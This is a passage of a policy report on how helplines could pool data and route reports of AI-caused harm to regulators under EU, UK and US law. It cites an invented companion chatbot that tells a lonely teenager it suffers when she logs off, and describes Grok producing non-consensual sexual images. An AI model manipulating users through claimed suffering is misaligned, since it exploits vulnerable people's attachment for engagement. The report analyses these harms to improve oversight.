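Even the larger amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 7.3, would barely affect the count for a familiar harm. Insafe's helplines recorded nearly 1,800 contacts about sexual extortion in the first quarter of 2026, and a count of that size varies by about 42 by chance. But if only three people in the whole network had described a chatbot that said it suffered, the noise would hide them. With the smaller amount, three might stand out, although a network that tracked 50 topics weekly would still get about one false alarm a week from the noise.

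Repeat callers make this harder. If one person can make up to ten contacts, the noise has to be ten times as large to give the same protection. Publishing every week also weakens the guarantee for anyone who appears more than once. For a person who appears in four weekly figures, the combined ε is 4, so the results could be up to 55 times as likely with her records as without them.

The network could get the smaller amount of noise either by trusting one body with the real figures or by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that adds up the helplines' numbers without revealing individual figures. Secure aggregation might be excessive for a dozen charities that already trust one another with monthly totals.

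Reports of rare new harms are the hardest to share safely. An unusual detail can help an analyst connect two cases, but it can also help a classmate recognise the person harmed. Withholding small counts and adding statistical noise both protect people by obscuring individual cases, so neither can preserve a warning signal that consists of only one or two cases.

When a chatbot causes the harm, helplines can often avoid this problem by describing the chatbot and leaving out the caller. "A companion app is telling users that it suffers when they log off" tells another helpline enough to recognise a similar case without revealing the caller's age, town or family. This is harder with fake nudes, because the distinctive details often concern the victim, the school or the boys who made the picture. A helpline could still describe the type of app and how the boys used it.

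### Who should hold the data

Any large collection of crisis conversations will attract people who want it for other purposes. Boyd writes that many groups wanted to buy Crisis Text Line's data, and that insurers, too, were really after the data. The board refused to sell, but it also had to keep the charity running, and some members supported Loris partly because it might bring in money. Other charities with tight budgets could face the same temptation.

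The police would be a poor choice to hold pooled records, since many people avoid seeking help for fear of being reported to the authorities. A regulator that can punish companies would be less frightening to callers, but it might want identifiable evidence for its cases. A public health institute or university is probably a better choice, because both are used to handling confidential records. Some callers distrust any public body, so the agreement should forbid using the data for policing or immigration enforcement. It should also set a date for deletion and give people who have used helplines a say in what the data is used for. If the network shares only monthly totals, the choice of who holds them matters much less, and one of the helplines could do it.

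AI companies have the strongest practical case for receiving details, because they can change the product. They are also the most likely to be able to identify the caller. A record of a 26-year-old woman who went into hospital in a particular week, after asking a chatbot about her dead brother, may be anonymous to a helpline in another country. But the chatbot's company could search its logs and perhaps find her account within minutes. It might then use her conversation to defend itself in court or to train its next model.

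Companies should get the findings but not the case records. A network could tell a company that, since 3 March, helplines in five countries had heard from 14 people whose chatbot claimed to suffer when they logged off. The company could search its logs for that behaviour and compare the date with the dates of its updates, without knowing who had called. The company would find it harder to dispute cases it couldn't see, so the body holding the data should let an independent reviewer check them.

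Some callers will want the company to see exactly what happened. The helpline can explain how to save the transcript and send it in, but the caller should decide whether to do so, preferably after the crisis has passed.

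## How reports reach regulators

In April 2026, four European Commission officials joined the Insafe helplines' early-warning meeting and, according to Better Internet for Kids, asked helplines to email them any past or future cases involving Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Commission was investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes large platforms manage the risks their services create. Helplines could therefore send evidence, within the limits on sharing personal data, directly to a body that can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

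### The request for Grok cases

In late December 2025, X gave Grok the ability to alter pictures of real people. Users had it put women and children in sexual poses and, according to the meeting notes, made around 3 million images without consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026.

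The officials also said that the investigation covers Grok only where it is part of X, not the separate Grok app. It examines whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new features in advance and did enough to reduce them. To send a usable case, a helpline would have to know which tool had made the picture, and victims often can't tell. Helplines in 15 countries gave reports at that meeting, and none of the reports mentions Grok. The notes don't name the tool behind the nudified picture in the Italian blackmail case.

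The helplines may have had few cases to send. According to Better Internet for Kids, X accounted for only 0.93% of the cases they traced to a particular social network between January and March 2026, or about 34 cases on all subjects. Many helplines don't record the platform, and adult victims wouldn't normally contact a children's helpline, but the count is still small for a scandal involving millions of images.

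Little is publicly known about what the helplines sent or whether the Commission used it. The investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December, more than seven months after the request. Some of the best evidence against X may come from its own documents. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Helpline cases would be more useful for showing what happened to the people in the pictures.

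DSA investigations are slow. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in a separate case, and X is now challenging that fine in court with the US government's support (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). In December 2026, an investigation of Meta that began in April 2024 reached only preliminary findings on scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made images of public figures. Meta can still reply before any decision (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

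If the Grok case also takes two years, the decision will come in January 2028. The DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases. Without them, a company may replace a chatbot several times before the Commission rules on the version that caused the harm.

### Trusted flaggers

Helplines can get a faster response by asking a platform to remove something. Anyone can report illegal content under the DSA, but platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and decide on them without undue delay. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, gives trusted flagger status to organisations that have shown expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. Several Insafe helplines are trusted flaggers, and Better Internet for Kids published the number of notices they sent in the first quarter of 2026.

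| Organisation | Country | Notices sent |
|---|---|---|
| e-Enfance | France | 1,858 |
| Telefono Azzurro | Italy | 311 |
| Red Barnet | Denmark | 136 |
| Offlimits | Netherlands | 12 |
| BEE SECURE | Luxembourg | 5 |
| Child Focus | Belgium | 0 |

E-Enfance sent 80% of the 2,322 notices, partly because France has a large population. Denmark's 136 notices amount to about 23 per million people, close to France's 27. The organisations' remits also differ. E-Enfance can flag scams, illegal products and threats to public security, while Child Focus covers only online violence and the protection of minors. But Telefono Azzurro sent only about five notices per million people, even though its remit is also fairly broad.

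Belgian children may have seen illegal material even though Child Focus reported zero notices, because its staff may have used ordinary reporting forms or passed material to a hotline. The number of notices shows how much each organisation uses its flagger status. It would be a poor measure of harm even if every organisation supplied a figure, and flaggers in Austria, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta did not.

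Trusted-flagger status probably helps. Better Internet for Kids recorded that, at the April meeting, the Portuguese helpline, which isn't on the list of flaggers, complained that Meta had done nothing about reports of children's personal details and intimate images. But the priority that flaggers get helps less when many notices arrive at once, as the Danish helpline had found with Telegram. The scheme also doesn't cover some cases. The Maltese helpline described a family who were stirring up hatred against social workers in private groups, and it could act only through the courts.

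Trusted-flagger notices are poorly suited to private conversations with chatbots. A notice has to identify a particular piece of illegal content so that the platform can find and remove it. Grok's pictures on X often met that requirement because users had posted them publicly. The invented companion app told the fifteen-year-old in private that it suffered, and that message isn't illegal. Deleting the message from her phone also wouldn't stop the app from sending it to someone else.

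A user, or an organisation acting for one, can instead complain to the national coordinator that a platform has broken the DSA. The coordinator must assess the complaint but does not have to open an investigation. Most Insafe centres have a good relationship with their coordinator, but their joint work seems to be mainly awareness campaigns and events.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, so it can apply to output that nobody publishes. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Three years before the ban began, the UK Safer Internet Centre warned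 about pupils making such images.

A ban on nudifying apps lets helplines report the app itself as well as flagging each picture, for example when five callers name the same app. This will work best against apps that have a known owner and are listed in an app store. A developer who hides behind a series of websites will be much harder to fine.

Vergnolle doubts that the EU needs new rules when it could enforce its existing ones more vigorously. Her argument is reasonable for Grok, because X already had to assess the risks of its service. However, the DSA's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they would not cover a small nudifying app.

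The invented companion app might fall under an older ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A helpline would have to argue that the app does this by telling lonely teenagers that its chatbot suffers when they are away. That argument is plausible, but several cases from different countries and a transcript would make it much stronger.

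Any person or organisation can complain to the authority that supervises the system if they think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under a set procedure, but it doesn't have to open a case. For private conversations, this is probably the best formal route an EU charity has.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. Companies normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone died. But this duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and generally not to ordinary chatbots. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package with both the nudifier ban and measures to simplify the Act (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The package postponed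 the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Since August 2025, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, including those that power the best-known chatbots, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice includes serious harm to mental health among these incidents, and calls for companies to make it easy for users and others to report incidents to them.

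A charity can't file one of these reports itself, but it can write to the company. The company would then find it hard to argue that it hadn't known. It could still decide that its chatbot hadn't caused the harm, and the charity and the public might not learn what it decided.

### Ofcom and super-complaints

Britain's Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another. A companion chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share anything may therefore fall outside it. Samaritans quotes Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, telling a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that she understood from her officials that not all chatbots were covered.

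In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would apply to a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but probably not to one that told a frightened girl it was in pain. Samaritans wants Ofcom to go further and monitor dependence on chatbots, including the distress people may feel when a company withdraws a chatbot they have become attached to. Helplines would be well placed to report this.

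Since the end of 2025, charities have been able to make Ofcom respond by submitting a super-complaint. The charity must first show that it represents users or the public, is independent and has relevant expertise. It must then provide evidence that a feature of online services, or the conduct of the companies that run them, risks causing significant harm. Ofcom has to publish a response, normally within about four months, including the time it takes to check that the charity qualifies.

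This procedure is a powerful tool for a widespread problem, such as a design feature that several companion apps share. It would work less well for an early warning about a single app, because Ofcom accepts a complaint about one service only if it is particularly important or concerns effects on a particularly large number of people. The procedure also applies only to services that the Act regulates, so it has the same gap for chatbots.

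Ofcom is investigating Grok on X. It also receives quarterly reports from X on how the platform handles users' reports of suspected hate and terror content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first quarterly report showed that X was reviewing users' reports more quickly, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content.

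### Medical devices

Britain's Yellow Card scheme also accepts reports about medical devices, including reports from charities. Its operator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), counts software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The US FDA applies a similar test. An app that claims to treat depression is therefore likely to be a device, while ChatGPT and most companion apps are not, even if millions of people use them for their mental health.

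When a product is a medical device, British manufacturers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days. American hospitals must also report deaths that a device may have caused, and anyone else may report voluntarily.

Suppose a man becomes suicidal after using both a licensed therapy app with 5,000 users and a general chatbot with 500 million. His psychiatrist could report the therapy app to the device regulator, which can take it off the market. A report about the chatbot would probably fall outside the regulator's remit, although far more people could be at risk from it. A company can also partly control which rules apply by choosing what it claims its product is for.

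### Complaints in the United States

Anyone in the United States, including a charity, can report a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC adds reports to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints. It may investigate if it sees a pattern, though no number of complaints obliges it to act. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

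Reports can also go to state attorneys general. *An Echo Chamber of One* reports that in December 2025 their national association wrote to leading AI companies to demand better protection against sycophantic and delusional replies. The paper cites this as evidence that enforcement bodies are ready to treat such replies as a consumer protection issue.

Victims of fake nudes have a stronger right under the federal Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. A charity can make the request if the victim has authorised it. Like trusted-flagger notices, the law applies to the image rather than the app that made it.

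California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. People injured by a breach of the law can sue, but the law gives charities no way to add their own evidence to the reports.

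The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could just mean that the chatbot has more users or suggests helplines more readily. Helplines could make the figure more useful by counting the people chatbots send them. For example, if 2,000 people arrived after 100,000 referrals, about 2% of referrals led to a contact. The first reports will be too late for early warning, because a referral made in January 2026 will appear in them about 18 months later.

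| Channel | Who may report | What triggers a report | Must anyone respond to a charity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA trusted-flagger notice | Approved organisations | Illegal content on a platform | Yes, the platform must decide promptly |
| AI Act complaint | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | The authority must consider it, but need not open a case |
| AI Act incident report | The company | Death, serious harm to health and some other harms | No |
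| Super-complaint to Ofcom | Organisations that qualify | Evidence of a risk of significant harm from regulated services | Yes, Ofcom must publish a response |
| Device report to the MHRA or FDA | Manufacturers must, anyone may | Harm or malfunction involving a medical device | No |
| Complaint to the FTC | Anyone | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | No |
| SB 243 report | Companies with companion chatbots | An annual deadline | No |

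Charities have the strongest rights where content is illegal or a service is clearly regulated, and the weakest where a legal product does harm in a private conversation. Regulators also have the fewest other ways of finding out about harm in these private conversations.

### Proposals for a reporting system

Several proposals would create a single place to report harm from AI. The most influential is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill. It recommends that government collect reports of adverse events, which developers would have to submit and users could submit voluntarily. Agencies that already have relevant powers would receive the reports, so a new AI regulator might not be necessary.

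Gailmard, Spence and colleagues develop the design in more detail in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, which compares 11 American reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aviation, cars, cybersecurity and AI. They recommend requiring companies to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, and leaving less severe ones to voluntary reporting. The two proposals agree closely, but several people worked on both, so the agreement isn't independent support.

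Both proposals would start with narrow criteria so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. But this could make regulators less likely to learn about harms nobody had anticipated, which is one of the main benefits Bommasani and colleagues expect. For example, no list written in advance would include a chatbot that says it suffers. It would make more sense to apply the narrow criteria only to companies' compulsory reports and let helplines and clinicians report anything serious or strange, with a free-text box for the details.

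California adopted part of the idea in another law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest AI developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, and members of the public can report them too. However, the definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control over a model, so ten calls to a helpline from chatbot users with delusions would not qualify.

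*An Echo Chamber of One* proposes a version of the Yellow Card scheme for AI in which clinicians would identify cases, a reporting channel would collect them, researchers and companies would work out the cause, and regulators would check that the company had fixed the problem. It also calls for companies to give users and their families an easy way to report harmful replies. The paper argues that each group has only part of the necessary knowledge, since clinicians see patients but don't know how the model works, while companies have the conversations but lack the clinical training to interpret them.

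The paper describes regulators as having the power to act but no signal to act on, though in Britain they may lack both for general chatbots. The MHRA could add a question about chatbots to its Yellow Card form fairly easily, but it can't order changes to a product that isn't a medical device. It would have to pass the report to Ofcom, whose powers over some chatbots are uncertain. A Yellow Card scheme for AI would therefore need a change in the law, or at least a formal agreement on which regulator must respond to which reports.

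Somebody also has to investigate the reports. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, an American project that academics and regulators set up in 1998 to investigate suspected drug reactions. It uncovered harms from cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials and routine reports had missed, led to changes in drug labels, and identified some problems faster than the FDA did alone. A similar team for AI could phone a nurse who reported "social withdrawal", ask the patient for a transcript, and check whether other services had received reports like it.

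### Objections and replies

Cost is an obvious objection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that America's new system of compulsory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. They reply that companies pay only when something goes wrong, and that preventing a few large incidents could easily cover the cost. The second argument is less convincing for mental health harms, because a prevented case doesn't appear as a saving in anyone's accounts.

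Helplines would need little time to write the reports. Insafe's helplines logged 17,103 contacts in the first quarter of 2026. If 2% of those had involved AI, writing up the roughly 340 cases at ten minutes each would have taken 57 hours, or about two hours per helpline. Most of the cost would be paying staff to read the reports and follow them up.

Regulators might also receive more poor reports than they can handle, especially after publicity. Drug regulators cope by screening reports statistically, and reports from trained helpline workers should contain less noise than complaints from the general public. But a regulator with two or three people to read them could still miss the important ones. American agencies are often short of staff, and Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

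Companies may fear that lawyers will use their reports against them. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless they have been wilfully negligent. The protection should cover the act of reporting rather than the harm. Otherwise, by reporting a teenager's death, a company could make it harder for the family to sue.

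Charities need protection too. A small helpline may worry about being sued if it mistakenly tells a regulator that a named app has harmed children. In the American drug and vaccine reporting systems, health professionals who report voluntarily are protected from civil claims. An AI scheme could offer the same protection to helplines that report in good faith.

Reporting systems could also multiply until nobody uses them properly. A single fake nude could already lead to a notice to the platform, a complaint about the app and a police report. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible and let agencies refer cases to one another. That works for AI in a heart monitor or an aircraft, but a general chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector. The simplest solution for helplines would be one short form, with a public body responsible for sending it to the right regulators.

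Even a well-designed reporting system will miss many cases. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as it is for some vaccine reactions. Companies may also be unaware of harm that occurs after a user logs off. Both problems are reasons to include frontline services, which have no commercial reason to hide a case and may hear what happened afterwards.

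### Who would pay

Trusted flaggers' work benefits regulators and the public, but the DSA doesn't fund it. Helplines can stop supplying data when their main funding ends, as the lack of data from Austria and Latvia shows. A reporting scheme that relied on charities' goodwill would lose data in the same way, probably without warning.

AI companies could pay the charities directly, but a charity that took their money might lose some of its rights. Trusted flaggers must be independent of the platforms, and a charity must also show its independence to make a super-complaint.

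A compulsory levy on companies would avoid much of this problem if a public body collected the money and decided who received it. Britain introduced one for gambling companies in April 2025 to replace voluntary donations. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year for research, prevention and treatment. A levy on AI would be harder to design, because the company that makes a model, the company that builds a companion app on it and the platform that hosts the results might all bear some responsibility. Funding the charities through general taxation would be simpler, but it would leave them exposed to budget cuts.

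The sums needn't be large. A half-time records worker at each of 27 helplines, at €30,000 each, would cost €810,000 a year, less than 1% of the fine the Commission imposed on X. The team analysing and investigating the reports would cost extra.

Funders should pay for staff and record-keeping rather than for each report. Payment per notice would have given e-Enfance 80% of the money in early 2026 and Child Focus nothing. It would also encourage helplines to label more contacts as AI-related, which would distort the counts the funding was meant to improve.
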